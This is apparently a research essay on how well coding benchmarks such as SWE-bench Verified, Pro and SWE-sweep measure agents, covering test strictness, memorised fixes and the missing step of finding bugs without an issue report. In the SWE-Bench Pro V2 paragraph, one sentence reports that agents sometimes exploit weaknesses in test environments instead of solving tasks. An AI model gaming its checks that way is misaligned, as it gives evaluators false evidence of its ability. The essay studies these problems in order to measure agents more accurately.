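Adding tests can remove false acceptances but not false rejections. As Wu and colleagues explain, if a patch must pass every test, a new test can only reduce the number of patches that pass. The easiest improvement is to run the tests the project already has, which would have caught the 7.8% of patches that failed them in the study by Wang and colleagues. Some failures still need to be excluded. The researchers ignored those that concerned only coding conventions, such as stray spaces at the end of a line.

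To prevent false rejections, benchmark designers have to loosen the tests or complete the descriptions. For pylint-4551, a test could examine the finished diagram instead of importing a helper function. For sympy-18199, they could drop the tests for the two missing issues or show the agent all three reports. Fuller descriptions also change what the benchmark measures, because an agent given a list of functions to write has fewer decisions to make.

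It is hard to write tests that accept correct patches and reject wrong ones, and current models rarely manage it. In *SWEPATCHTEST*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had agents write tests for 619 tasks from Pro, DeepSWE and a multilingual version of SWE-bench, then ran the tests on 82,579 patches that the official graders had already labelled correct or wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected 88.6% of the wrong patches but accepted only 50.2% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 4.8's tests were more balanced, rejecting 74.1% of the wrong patches and accepting 76.5% of the correct ones.

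Lu and colleagues also counted the tasks for which an agent's tests failed on the old code, passed on the gold patch and matched the official verdict on every other patch. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result, with 9.2% of tasks. The standard is demanding because an average task comes with about 133 patches. But the same model's tests failed on the old code and passed on the gold patch in 59.3% of tasks, so passing this simpler check is weak evidence that tests will match the official verdict on other patches. SWE-bench's creators used the simpler check to select their fail-to-pass tests.

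The official labels can be wrong too. One task is based on a bug in the web server Caddy, which crashed at startup when a setting called `default_bind` contained more than one network address. GPT-5.6 Sol's test ignored the order of the addresses, which the official tests check, so it accepted a patch labelled "wrong". It also required an error message when the setting was empty, so it rejected a patch labelled "correct". The issue specifies neither the order nor the error message. The official grader may therefore have wrongly rejected the first patch, even though Lu and colleagues had tried to exclude tasks with overly strict tests.

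Auditing each patch separately avoids some of these problems, but it is expensive. Yao and colleagues tried auditing only a few patches per task and running the resulting tests on all the others. This cut the cost by about 85%, to roughly $4,000 for three benchmarks. However, the separate audits had also rejected only about half of the 1,863 patches that the cheaper method rejected. Sharing tests brings back the original problem, because a test written with one patch in mind is used to judge patches that its writer never saw. Yao and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to unclear task descriptions.

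Better tests cannot resolve ambiguity in an issue description. For the Matplotlib issue, someone has to decide whether a reloaded figure should keep its canvas before anyone can write a fair test. In an open-source project, a contributor can ask the maintainers. Maintainers also reject some working patches for reasons unrelated to the code's behaviour.

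## Which work the tasks sample, and how much of it models have seen

Even a perfect grader would measure only how well an agent does on the benchmark's own tasks. How well the score predicts performance on other programming work depends on how closely the tasks resemble that work and how many of them were in the model's training data.

### What the selection filters remove

SWE-bench kept about one in forty of the pull requests it collected. Its filters are meant to leave tasks that a program can grade, but each filter also removes a particular kind of work.

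Every task needs a written issue for the agent to work from, so the benchmark leaves out work that nobody reported. For example, a developer may notice a fault while reading code and fix it without filing an issue, or a team may build a feature that it planned in a meeting.

The tasks also come only from changes that maintainers merged, which excludes every proposal they refused. Maintainers of popular projects reject many requests and postpone others, sometimes indefinitely. These decisions can take as much judgement as writing a fix, but they produce no patch to grade.

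The pull request has to change the test files, which excludes most documentation work and many changes to configuration or visual layout. The need for a fail-to-pass test also excludes most refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does, because a test that passes on the new code would normally have passed on the old code too. Brand and Denain cite an Amazon analysis that classes 4% of SWE-bench Verified tasks as refactoring. Even these must have changed something that a test can detect, such as the name of a function.

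These benchmarks also exclude most deletions, for a similar reason. A developer who removes an unused feature usually removes its tests too, so no test is left that fails before the change and passes after it. A few deletions remain. For example, the gold patch for one task from Astropy, a Python library for astronomy, removes seven lines that automatically converted certain arrays to another type, and a test can check that the conversion no longer happens.

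OpenAI's review for Verified narrowed the sample again by removing vague issues. Brand and Denain point out that a developer with more context might have solved some of them. They add that in ordinary jobs, people who request a change often rely on the engineer to work out the details.

### Small fixes in well-known projects

Brand and Denain's June 2025 analysis for Epoch AI found that nearly half of Verified's 500 tasks come from Django and that five projects together supply more than 80%. Django's share was already 37% in the full benchmark (850 of 2,294 tasks), according to Willison's (2026) *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*. An agent that improves by ten percentage points on the Django tasks alone gains almost five points on Verified as a whole.

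Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier, and some were 12 years old at the time of the analysis. One concerns the move from Python 2 to Python 3. Such problems still occur in old company software, but the sample contains little code in the style of recent Python projects.

The Amazon analysis classifies 87% of the tasks as bug fixes and 9% as feature requests. Most of the gold patches are small. They change an average of 14 lines for tasks that OpenAI's reviewers estimated would take 15 minutes to an hour, and 50 lines for those estimated at one to four hours.

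The time estimates may be too low. METR had engineers fix four of the tasks labelled as taking under 15 minutes, and the fixes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Four tasks are too few to correct the estimates, and Brand and Denain note that METR did not specify how well the engineers knew the projects.

Brand and Denain concluded that Verified mainly tests whether an agent can find its way around a Python codebase and fix small, clearly described faults, and wrote that near-perfect scores would be strong evidence of this ability. Models have since reached that level. Vals AI, a company that tests models, lists Claude Opus 5 at 98% on the tasks estimated to take under 15 minutes and 90% on those estimated to take one to four hours. DeepSeek V4 Pro passed every task estimated to take more than an hour, though there are only 45.

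### Benchmarks with a wider range of work

SWE-bench Pro includes larger changes and additional languages, and it drops the original requirement that someone had filed an issue for the change. SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 tasks in nine languages, and *SWE Atlas* (2026) includes refactoring. But the refactoring tasks also come from merged pull requests, so they still represent work that a project wanted and completed.

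A few newer benchmarks start from work that nobody had done. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) had engineers write 100 change requests for codebases they knew well. Some requests come from issues that had stayed open for years, others from changes the engineer wished someone had made. The tasks cover 87 projects and 11 languages, and the median reference solution changes 471 lines. This sample is also biased, because the team chose final tasks that were difficult for current models.

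### What models remember

Companies train language models on large amounts of public code and text, which can include a project's issues, release notes and later versions. For a model trained in 2025, that data probably includes years of Django code written after most of the Django issues in Verified. The model could therefore reproduce a fix even if the benchmark was not in its training data.

Researchers could search the training data of StarCoder directly because it is an open model. *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan, 2025) reports that 10.6% of the Verified tasks were found there. Most leading models' training data is private, so the evidence about them comes mainly from their answers.

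In its February 2026 audit, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every Verified task. GPT-5 had the gold patch and tests and could try different approaches over 15 turns. A judge model rated how much task-specific information each reply added. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much.

All three models reproduced parts of some tasks. GPT-5.2 recalled the two lines that fix Django's login bug but put them in the wrong place. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and method of the Astropy deletion and quoted the comment above the deleted code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash received only the identifier of a task about usernames in Django and returned the patch with the correct line numbers. A good programmer might write the same fix but could not guess the line numbers without seeing the file.

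OpenAI published examples but did not report what share of the tasks each model could recall. The same procedure found fewer and milder cases in Pro, and no model reproduced a complete Pro patch.

Recall can also appear in a model's reasoning as it works on a task. In django-14725, a user wants to stop a group of web forms from creating new records. The tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, but the issue doesn't give that name. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had an `edit_only` parameter "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", which OpenAI traced to the release notes. Any developer who had used Django 4.1 could also have known the name. But the task uses code from before that version, and an agent working only from the issue and that code would have had to guess the name.

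### Why strict tests reward memory

OpenAI found this case among 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 had solved even though the company considered them almost impossible. Let s be the chance that an agent with no memory of the task writes a correct patch, and g the chance that a correct patch also has the detail the test requires. The agent then passes with probability s × g. If remembering the fix guarantees a pass, memory raises that probability by 1 − s × g, which is large for these tasks because g is small.

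Suppose s is 90%. If the test is fair, every correct patch passes, so g is 1 and memory raises the chance of passing from 90% to 100%. If the test is so strict that only one correct patch in ten passes, memory raises the chance from 9% to 100%. As agents improve and s approaches 1, the gain from memory shrinks towards zero on fair tasks but stays near 90 points on the strict task. Memory can therefore greatly affect the ranking of strong models, most of which already solve the fair tasks.

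A model can benefit from remembering even part of a patch. For django-14725, remembering one parameter name was enough to meet a requirement that the model could not have discovered through skill alone.

### How much memory adds to a score

If a model can recall the fix for a task, passing that task is weak evidence of skill. But the model may still be able to solve the task without recalling the fix. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a run in which the model developed and tested its own solution, then submitted a patch with exactly the same helper functions as the gold patch. A recalled fix can also be wrong, as GPT-5.2's version of the login fix was.

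Models can fail tasks that they partly recall. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) revealed each Verified issue to a model piece by piece, without showing it any code. Human experts looked for correct details in its responses that could not have come from the prompt. Every model tested showed some recall on more than 65% of the tasks, and recalled parts of the patch or tests on more than 18%. GPT-5.1 resolved only 44.6% of the tasks, so on at least a fifth of them it showed some recall but still failed.

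Anthropic tried to measure the effect by removing tasks with suspicious patches. An auditor model compared the models' patches with the gold patches and flagged similarities that independent work would be unlikely to produce. At Anthropic's main setting, this removed 8% to 15% of the tasks in Verified, Pro and Multilingual. On the full Verified set, Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8%. Removing the flagged tasks reduced the newer model's lead by at most 3.5 points.

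So copied patches are unlikely to explain the improvement. But the screen would probably miss a case like `edit_only`, because a single remembered name leaves little text to match. It also tests only the difference between the two models' scores, and both could still be too high.

Familiarity with a project may help even when a model does not remember the fix. Prathifkumar and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet only the text of an issue and asked which files needed changes. The models named every file in the gold patch for 65% and 63% of the Verified tasks, but for 8% to 19% of the tasks in three comparison sets. Some of the difference may arise because Verified's fixes are small, and it is easier to name every file when there is only one.

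The gap also narrows when the models are given a list of the project's files. With that list, Claude 3.5 found at least one correct file for 83.6% of the Verified tasks and 87.2% of the tasks in a comparison set from January 2025. An agent can always list the files in a real run, so remembering file locations probably gives it less of an advantage than the first result suggests.

Chen and colleagues tested familiarity more directly by disguising the Verified projects. They reworded the issues and renamed the projects' own files, classes and functions. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. They also reordered code within files and rewrote the code near the fault without changing what it did.

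The full disguise lowered the scores of four models by 6.0 to 14.4 points. The largest drop was for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which was tested only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of recall. For the other three models, new names alone lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the issue lowered them by at most 2. In one Django task, an agent took 217 actions instead of 37 to reach the same patch.

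Misleading names could confuse even an agent with no memory of Django. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the test on 110 tasks newer than GPT-5.4-mini, and the model scored 17.3% with and without the disguise. This supports their explanation, but 17.3% is only 19 solved tasks. On Verified, the same model solved about a quarter fewer tasks with the disguise. A similar drop here would be four or five tasks, which chance could hide.

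### Fresh and private tasks

To separate skill from known answers, *SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) examined 251 passing patches from SWE-agent with GPT-4, then at the top of the SWE-bench leaderboard. For 82 of them, the solution appeared in the issue or the comments below it. Another 78 were wrong, incomplete or in the wrong place, but passed because the tests were weak. Excluding both groups lowered the agent's score from 12.47% to 3.97%.

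Leaked answers account for 3.6 points of that drop and weak tests for 3.4. The other 1.5 points come from 35 patches that the leaderboard had counted even though their logs did not show that every test passed. Brand and Denain object to calling a suggested fix a leak, because many projects ask users to suggest one. The report of Django's login bug, for instance, contained the exact two lines of the gold patch. Answers in the comments also don't matter in the standard format, which gives the agent only the issue itself.

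Aleithan and colleagues then collected 548 newer issues and ran the same agent on them. Its patches passed the tests for 32 issues (5.8%), but the researchers judged only three of those patches correct, a score of 0.55%. Much of the fall to 0.55% therefore reflects weak tests. The new set also left out Django, the largest source of tasks in the original.

*SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) also reports a large drop, from 43.2% on Verified to 19.3% on recent issues with identical settings. Among the recent issues, the best agent resolved 23.0% of those from SWE-bench's original projects and 18.9% of those from other projects, although the other projects were generally simpler. Familiarity with a project may therefore explain a few points of the drop, but most of it must have another cause, possibly the human review that removed unclear tasks from Verified.

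AI Productivity, a website that covers AI tools, gives 2026 results from SWE-rebench, a benchmark that keeps adding new GitHub issues. Morph, which sells tools for coding agents, compares the public part of Pro with the private code that Scale AI bought from startups.

| Model | Older or public tasks | Fresh or private tasks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% (Verified) | 17.3% (SWE-rebench) | Chen and colleagues |
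| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% (Verified) | 65.3% (SWE-rebench, issues from early 2026) | Anthropic; AI Productivity |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% (Pro, public) | 51.5% (Pro, commercial) | Morph |

These gaps reflect both memory and differences in difficulty. For GPT-5.4-mini, the experiment with disguised projects helps separate the two. The disguise lowered its Verified score to 35.6% and left its score on the fresh tasks unchanged, so the gap fell from 29.5 points to 18.3. This 11.2-point drop is a rough estimate of how much familiarity had raised the Verified score. The greater difficulty of the fresh tasks probably explains much of the remaining gap, though the disguise may not have removed the full effect of memory.

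The gap on Pro is about 10 points, with a margin of error of roughly 7 points either way due to the choice of tasks. Private code may also be harder to work with, for example because it has less documentation. When Pro came out in 2025, the best score on the commercial part was 17.8%, while Scale AI put the top scores on the public part at around 23%. The best commercial score has since almost tripled. Memorised fixes are unlikely to explain that improvement, because the commercial code is not publicly available for training.

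Scores on the public part of Pro are now close to the maximum. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired or discarded 480 of its 731 tasks, and 11 systems then resolved between 87.2% and 99.4% of the remaining 642. The team also restricted network access and graded each patch in a clean copy of the environment, because agents can sometimes exploit weaknesses in a test environment instead of solving the task. The repaired descriptions state more of what the tests require, so remembering a hidden detail helps less, but the tasks are also easier. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that models may still have memorised some of the fixes.

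Benchmarks with newly written tasks offer better protection against models having already seen the solutions. The changes in DeepSWE were never part of the original projects. ExpertCrowd-SWE forbids tasks based on bugs already fixed in public and keeps 76 of its 100 tasks private. Vrdoljak and colleagues report that Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra, all from different companies, score between 71.4% and 72.3% on DeepSWE.

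The four models that tie on DeepSWE are far apart on ExpertCrowd-SWE. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 67.3%, GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 40.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash between 32% and 34%. These scores include partial credit, and the two lower-scoring models earned full credit in fewer than 4% of their runs. Both benchmarks use original tasks, so memorised fixes are unlikely to explain why the models tie only on DeepSWE. Differences in the benchmarks' tasks, grading or scaffolds could explain it.

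## What the issue report does for the agent

In every benchmark described so far, a person has found something wrong or missing and written it down before the agent starts. Perfect tests and no memorised fixes would not change this. An agent that scores 95% on Verified has passed the tests for nearly all of 500 problems that people found, described and thought worth solving. That score does not measure how the agent would do if it had to find the problems itself, which several research groups measured in 2026.

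### From odd behaviour to a checked repair

Maintaining software involves at least seven steps. Someone notices odd behaviour, judges that it is a defect and not a deliberate choice, and decides that it deserves work. Someone then sets the scope of the change, locates the cause, writes the repair and checks it. For the Django login bug, other people had completed the first four steps before any agent saw the task:

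| Step | In the Django login bug | Who does it in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing odd behaviour | Some logins trigger a pointless database query and a slow calculation | The person who reports the issue |
| Judging it a defect | Neither operation can help the visitor log in | The reporter, and the maintainers who merge a fix |
| Deciding it deserves work | The project accepts a change | The maintainers |
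| Setting the scope | Stop early if the username or password is missing | The reporter, and the developer who writes the tests |
| Locating the cause | The function `authenticate()` | The agent, often with clues from the issue |
| Repairing | Two lines in the right place | The agent |
| Checking | No needless query, and email logins still work | The agent, then the hidden tests |

This issue was unusually complete. The reporter had already suggested the repair, so the agent had little left to locate. Other issues often include an error message or a short example that reproduces the problem. Either one shortens the search, and an example also gives the agent a way to check its work.

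A project's issue tracker contains misunderstandings, duplicates and requests that the maintainers refuse, and the text of an issue may not show whether it is one of these. SWE-bench keeps only issues that led to a merged change, so an agent never loses points by assuming that an issue is valid.

SWE-bench Pro's longer instructions can specify even more. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench*, the website of a competing benchmark, shows one that has 6,008 characters and contains about 39 names from the code. The task is to add Google Books as a source of book data for the Open Library project. The instruction even gives the case for doing the work, under the heading "Why should we work on this and what is the measurable impact?" Snorkel AI had a reason to pick an extreme example, so this one may not be typical.

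The chance that an agent working alone fixes a given defect is a product of two factors:

chance of a fix = chance that the agent picks out the defect × chance that it repairs the defect once it knows about it

A resolve rate estimates only the second factor, and only for problems that someone reported, maintainers accepted and a test can detect. The benchmark sets the first factor to 1 by supplying the problem. If that factor is small in practice, a high resolve rate is a poor guide to how well an agent would maintain a codebase by itself.

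### SWE-sweep: the same kind of bug without the report

To measure both factors together, Lieret, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-sweep*, gave agents whole repositories and asked them to find and fix as many bugs as they could. The team is based mainly at Meta and includes two of SWE-bench's creators. Its benchmark covers 100 repositories in 22 programming languages, from small date libraries to NumPy and the Go language's own tools. The repositories contain 4,068 known bugs in total, with between 4 and 239 in each.

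SWE-bench uses a different snapshot of the code for each task, but SWE-sweep needs one snapshot per project that contains many bugs at once. To find it, the researchers estimated when each bug had existed. They counted a bug as present from the last time a developer changed the lines that its fix later edited until the maintainers merged that fix. This gave them the number of bugs likely to be present at each commit, or saved version of the code. They tested up to ten commits near the peak and chose the one where they could reproduce the most bugs as the base commit.

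Many fixes and tests did not fit the older code, so the researchers had an agent adapt them. The final set includes 1,806 bugs that depend on an adapted fix or test. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model in the study, resolved 5.0% of these and 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

Without a report, an agent can recognise a bug only if the repository shows what the code should do. SWE-sweep calls such a bug discoverable. The evidence can be documentation, an existing test, a declared data type, a published standard that the code claims to follow or the definition of a mathematical function. For example, the documentation of aiohttp, a Python library for web requests, states that a certain error carries the status code of the server's response. The library created the error without the status code, so a careful reader could spot the fault. The researchers rejected a change that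 made gson, a Java library, accept text where it expected a number, because nothing in the repository indicated that it should. A few failures, such as a crash or lost data, need no such evidence because they count as wrong in any program.

Three language models classified every candidate, and the team kept a bug only if all three classified it as discoverable every time. This removed 40% of the candidates. Four of the researchers then reviewed a random sample of 50 bugs from the final set. Before seeing the models' reasoning, at least three of the four judged 49 of them discoverable.

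Grading follows SWE-bench. A bug counts as resolved if all its hidden tests pass and the repository's original tests still pass, so an agent that breaks one of those original tests scores zero for the entire repository. Fixing a bug outside the list does not affect the score. Agents receive these rules and the definition of a discoverable bug, but have no access to the internet or the project's history.

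GPT-5.6 Sol resolved 4.7% of the SWE-sweep bugs and cost about $7,000 to run on the 100 repositories. The much cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna resolved 2.5%, and Claude Opus 5 resolved 1.3%. On Verified, Vals AI lists Sol at 96.2% and Opus 5 at 97.0% with the same simple scaffold. In October, *全新代码智能体基准 SWE-sweep 发布* (杨, 2026), a news report on the benchmark's release, listed a higher top SWE-sweep score of 9.5%, set by OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra.

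Sol and Opus 5 score nearly the same on Verified but behave very differently without an issue report. Opus 5 read more files, an average of 159 per repository against Sol's 113. But Sol tried to fix about 4,000 bugs and Opus 5 about 390, according to counts made by language models. An issue-based benchmark cannot detect this difference, because each task includes a report of something to fix.

### Knowing what is wrong and knowing where

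The low scores could mean that agents fail to find the bugs, or that they find them but fail to repair them. To find out which, Lieret and colleagues restored the missing information piece by piece. They used the first 20 repositories in alphabetical order, which contain 684 bugs. Some agents received the names of the files that the human fixes had changed, or the exact line ranges. Others received the text of the original issues. In most conditions one agent handled all the bugs in a repository, but in two each bug had its own run.

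| Information given | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 2.0% |
| File names | 11.0% | 4.8% |
| Line ranges | 19.2% | 10.7% |
| Line ranges, one run per bug | 39.2% | 31.3% |
| Issue texts | 75.3% | 36.8% |
| Issue texts and line ranges | 78.1% | 43.8% |
| Issue texts and line ranges, one run per bug | 87.3% | 82.9% |

Compared with giving Sol no information, providing the exact line ranges raised its score by about 14 percentage points, while providing the issue texts raised it by about 70. Sol repaired about 33 bugs with no information, 131 with the line ranges, and 515 with the issue texts. If we assume that it could also have repaired those 33 bugs with the issue texts, then with no information it found only about one in sixteen of the bugs it could repair.

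An issue often contains clues about location, so this comparison does not fully separate the effect of knowing what is wrong from the effect of knowing where it is. Once Sol had the issue texts, adding the line ranges raised its score by only 2.8 points. The reports may have included the right location or made it easy to find, since an agent can run the user's example and follow the error.

The two conditions with one run per bug give a cleaner comparison because they differ only in whether the agent gets the report. In both, the agent knows which lines the human fix changed and has no other bug to deal with. Sol resolved 39.2% of the bugs without the report and 87.3% with it, so for at least 48% of the bugs it succeeded only with the report. The median fix in SWE-sweep edits seven lines in one file, so the places the agent is shown are usually small. In these cases the agent was already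 looking at the right code but did not know that the behaviour was odd, or that it counted as a defect.

The records of the full runs, which include a few bugs that the researchers later removed, show the same pattern. For 38.5% of the bugs, Sol opened at least one file that needed a fix. It edited such a file for 21.5% of the bugs but resolved only 5.0%. Even when it edited every file that the human fix changed, it resolved only about a quarter of the bugs.

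### Other explanations for the gap

Part of the low score comes from having to handle many bugs in one run. With the line ranges but no issue texts, giving each bug its own run doubled Sol's score and nearly tripled Luna's. With both the line ranges and the issue texts, it raised Sol's score from 78.1% to 87.3% and Luna's from 43.8% to 82.9%. Luna can therefore repair most of these bugs one at a time, but repairs only about half as many when it has to handle them together. Combining bugs in one run lowers Sol's score less, since Sol resolved three-quarters of the bugs in shared runs once it had the reports.

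Neither conflicts between repairs nor the loss of all points for breaking a single old test can explain the score of 4.8%, because an agent with the issue texts makes far more correct repairs under the same rules and still reaches 75.3%.

A limited budget is not a convincing explanation either. Each run could take up to 1,000 steps and 12 hours. In the 400 runs the researchers examined, the longest used 648 steps and 5.5 hours, and every run ended when the agent chose to submit. More attempts help a little. On the five repositories with the most bugs, one run of Luna resolved 1.6% of the bugs. Ten runs in sequence, each continuing from the previous run's code, resolved 3.5%, and ten independent runs together resolved 4.1%.

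A better-organised search helps more. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) asked agents to list a repository's bugs without repairing them, and compared the lists with what maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. Agents that reviewed a whole repository at once found under 1% of those bugs. Giving each small group of files its own session raised the share about tenfold, and the best result was 20.8%. SWE-sweep's single run per repository probably understates what agents could find with such a system. But even the condition with one run per bug, where agents no longer have to search, reaches only 39.2%.

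Scores also depend heavily on the repository. Sol resolved 13.4% of the bugs in repositories with fewer than 100,000 lines of code and 1.2% in those with more than 500,000. It fixed 6 of 11 bugs in dayjs, a small date library, and none of the 112 in the D language compiler. Large repositories tend to contain more of the listed bugs, so they lower the overall score. If every repository had equal weight, Sol's score would be 10.3% instead of 4.7%. The results with file names suggest that size is only part of the problem, because Sol still resolved only 11.0% of the bugs when it knew which files to read and didn't have to search the rest.

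Every prompt with extra information also gives the number of bugs in the repository. An agent that knows there are 45 bugs may keep looking longer, which could account for some of the rise from 4.8% to 11.0%. The bug count cannot explain the difference in results between the line ranges and the issue texts, because both prompts include it.

Overly strict tests are harder to rule out. Lieret and colleagues argue that few tests can be unfair, since Sol passes them for 87.3% of the bugs. But Sol has the report in that condition, and the report may contain a detail that the tests require and the repository does not reveal. In a stricter check, they gave an agent only the repository and the hidden tests, and it looked for evidence to support everything the tests require. It succeeded for 87.6% of the bugs. If the tests for the other 12.4% are all impossible to pass without the report, and the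 same share applies to the 684 bugs, unfair tests would account for at most 12.4 points of the 48-point gap, leaving about 36.

The ablation cannot address the objection that SWE-sweep's list of bugs is incomplete. The list includes only bugs that someone reported and the maintainers fixed, so the 4.7% is a share of those bugs, and an agent gets no credit for finding others. Sol tried to fix about 4,000 bugs and resolved about 190 on the list, so most of its work did not count toward the score. The model-based count does not establish how many of the other fixes were correct, or whether maintainers would want them.

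A report tells the agent what is wrong and which of the repository's many faults the grader will count, which also affects how to read the 75.3%. Line ranges reveal much of the same information about which faults count, which is another reason to trust the comparison between 39.2% and 87.3% more than the one between 4.8% and 75.3%. Memory may also raise the scores with reports, because the fixes are public and the text of an issue could prompt a model to recall one.

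SWE-sweep shows a wide gap between what agents can repair and what they can find, but it has no human score for comparison, so it does not show that people would find more under the same conditions. People did not find these bugs quickly either. At the base commit, the lines that needed repair had typically gone unchanged for 481 days, and the fix came another 293 days later. A skilled developer with 12 hours and an unfamiliar repository might also find only a small share of the bugs.

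### Active-SWE: no report, but a list of files

In *Benchmarking Coding Agents for Proactive Bug Fixing without Issue Reports*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2026) remove the report but give the agent more guidance. Their benchmark, Active-SWE, provides the files that the human fix changed and a list of six bug categories, such as faulty calculations and unhandled errors. Of its 400 tasks, 300 each come from a single merged fix. The other 100 each combine two fixes, and the agent earns credit only if it resolves every bug. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score, 20.0%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 18.5%.

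These scores are well above those on SWE-sweep, and the list of files seems to be an important reason. When Li and colleagues added five other files to the list, the score of the open model GLM-5.2 stayed at 15.0%. It fell to 10.0% with twenty extra files and to 2.5% when the list included every source file in the repository. These scores are all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests a sample of about 40 tasks, so the last figure probably represents one solved task.

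The researchers also tested reviewing a repository in pieces. They gave GLM-5.2 two small projects with ten recorded bugs each. It fixed none when it reviewed each project as a whole. When it reviewed a few files at a time, it fixed two bugs in one project and one in the other. A test on 20 bugs is weak evidence by itself, but the result agrees with the much larger improvement in PROBE.

On a subset of the tasks, Li and colleagues compared agents with and without the issue report. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 59.0% with it and 26.0% without it, and GLM-5.2 resolved 58.0% and 17.0%. Without the report, the two models kept 44% and 29% of their scores. In SWE-sweep's conditions with line ranges and separate runs, Sol kept 45% and Luna 38%. The benchmarks differ in their models, scaffolds and tasks, but in both, agents made fewer than half as many successful repairs when they knew where to look but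 had no report.

Active-SWE screens bugs less strictly than SWE-sweep for whether an agent could reasonably recognise them. Three language models sorted the merged fixes into bug categories after reading the report and the patch, but they did not have to check that the repository showed the correct behaviour. Some tasks may therefore depend on facts that appear only in the report, which would exaggerate the effect of removing it. The scaffold also affects scores more on Active-SWE than on SWE-sweep. On a subset of Active-SWE, Opus 4.8 scored 21.0% with Claude Code and 12.0% with mini-SWE-agent, the simple scaffold that SWE-sweep uses. Switching Opus 5 to Claude Code on SWE-sweep made almost no difference.

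### When the ticket already exists

Much paid engineering begins with a ticket, a written request from a customer, a manager or a colleague, and many people use coding agents by typing in what they want changed. A company with a backlog of confirmed bugs needs to know how many an agent can fix, and a resolve rate indicates that better than a SWE-sweep score does. Testing agents with the issue text also helps diagnose their failures. Without the runs that included it, nobody could have told whether agents failed on SWE-sweep because they could not find the bugs or because they could not repair them.

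A ticket can leave far more to the engineer than a SWE-bench issue does. Requests in ExpertCrowd-SWE have a median length of 148 words, while SWE-bench issues average 195, yet the ExpertCrowd-SWE requests call for changes many times larger. Someone has still noticed the need and decided that it deserves work, but the agent has to decide much more of the scope. This may be one reason Claude Opus 5.5 scores much lower on ExpertCrowd-SWE than on SWE-bench Verified, although the ExpertCrowd-SWE tasks are also harder by design.

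The defence is weaker when SWE-bench scores are used to assess how far a model can act without human help, as OpenAI has done. That assessment also needs to measure the work that people do before the agent starts. An agent maintaining a codebase unattended would have no tickets to work from, so SWE-sweep's 4.7% would be more relevant than the same model's 96.2% on Verified.

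## Choosing which defects to fix and when to change nothing

An agent that works without tickets must find odd behaviour and judge whether it is a defect, whether it matters enough to fix, and whether the code needs a change now. The answers can differ. Django's login bug was a defect because it caused a database query that nobody wanted, but maintainers with more urgent problems could reasonably have left it for years. After they merged the fix, a developer who came across the old report should have changed nothing.

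SWE-sweep mainly tests the first judgement. Lieret and colleagues excluded refactoring, new features and changes that only made a function stricter about input it already handled predictably when they chose its bugs.

Two other benchmarks from 2026 test whether agents find the bugs that matter and whether they leave code alone when nothing needs fixing. For the first, PROBE compares the bugs that agents report with the bugs that maintainers later fixed. For the second, FixedBench gives agents reports of bugs that have already been fixed. The two teams share several members, and both include staff of LogicStar, a company in this field that may have a commercial interest in the results.

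### Comparing agents' findings with maintainers' fixes

To build PROBE, Paina and colleagues took 20 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects as they stood on 1 January 2025 and identified which of the bugs then present the maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. They started from all 13,254 commits of the period rather than the issue tracker, so their list can include bugs that developers fixed without anyone reporting them. A language model picked out the commits that fixed bugs and described each bug separately. An agent then looked for each bug in the January 2025 code, and the researchers dropped any introduced later.

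This left 2,457 reference bugs. The list has some errors, since the researchers rejected 12 of the 100 bugs that they checked by hand.

A language model compares each of an agent's reports, or findings, with the reference bugs. It counts a match if removing the cause of one would also remove the other. Two measures summarise the result:

- recall = reference bugs that at least one finding matches ÷ all reference bugs
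- precision = findings that match at least one reference bug ÷ all findings

Low recall means the agent missed most of the bugs the maintainers fixed. Low precision means most of its reports didn't match anything the maintainers fixed in that period. GPT-5.6 Sol, at high reasoning effort, reported 8,285 bugs. About 555 of those reports matched a reference bug, a precision of 6.7%, and together they covered 512 of the 2,457 reference bugs, a recall of 20.8%.

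| Model and reasoning effort | Findings | Recall | Precision | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 8,285 | 20.8% | 6.7% | $1,185 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low | 3,903 | 11.4% | 7.5% | $276 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, extra high | 6,636 | 17.3% | 7.1% | $131 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low | 2,027 | 5.3% | 6.5% | $8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, high | 5,019 | 15.2% | 8.1% | $73 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, medium | 3,472 | 7.9% | 5.8% | $421 |

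Sol has the highest recall in the study, and DeepSeek has the highest precision. Recall is strongly correlated with the number of findings (0.94), while precision stays between about 5% and 8%. Sol reported more than twice as many bugs at high effort as at low effort, but the findings were no more likely to be ones that maintainers fixed, so the extra reasoning did not make it better at choosing among bugs.

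Average recall also differs a great deal between projects. It is 3% on sqlglot, which supplies a fifth of the reference bugs, and 41% on liquidjs.

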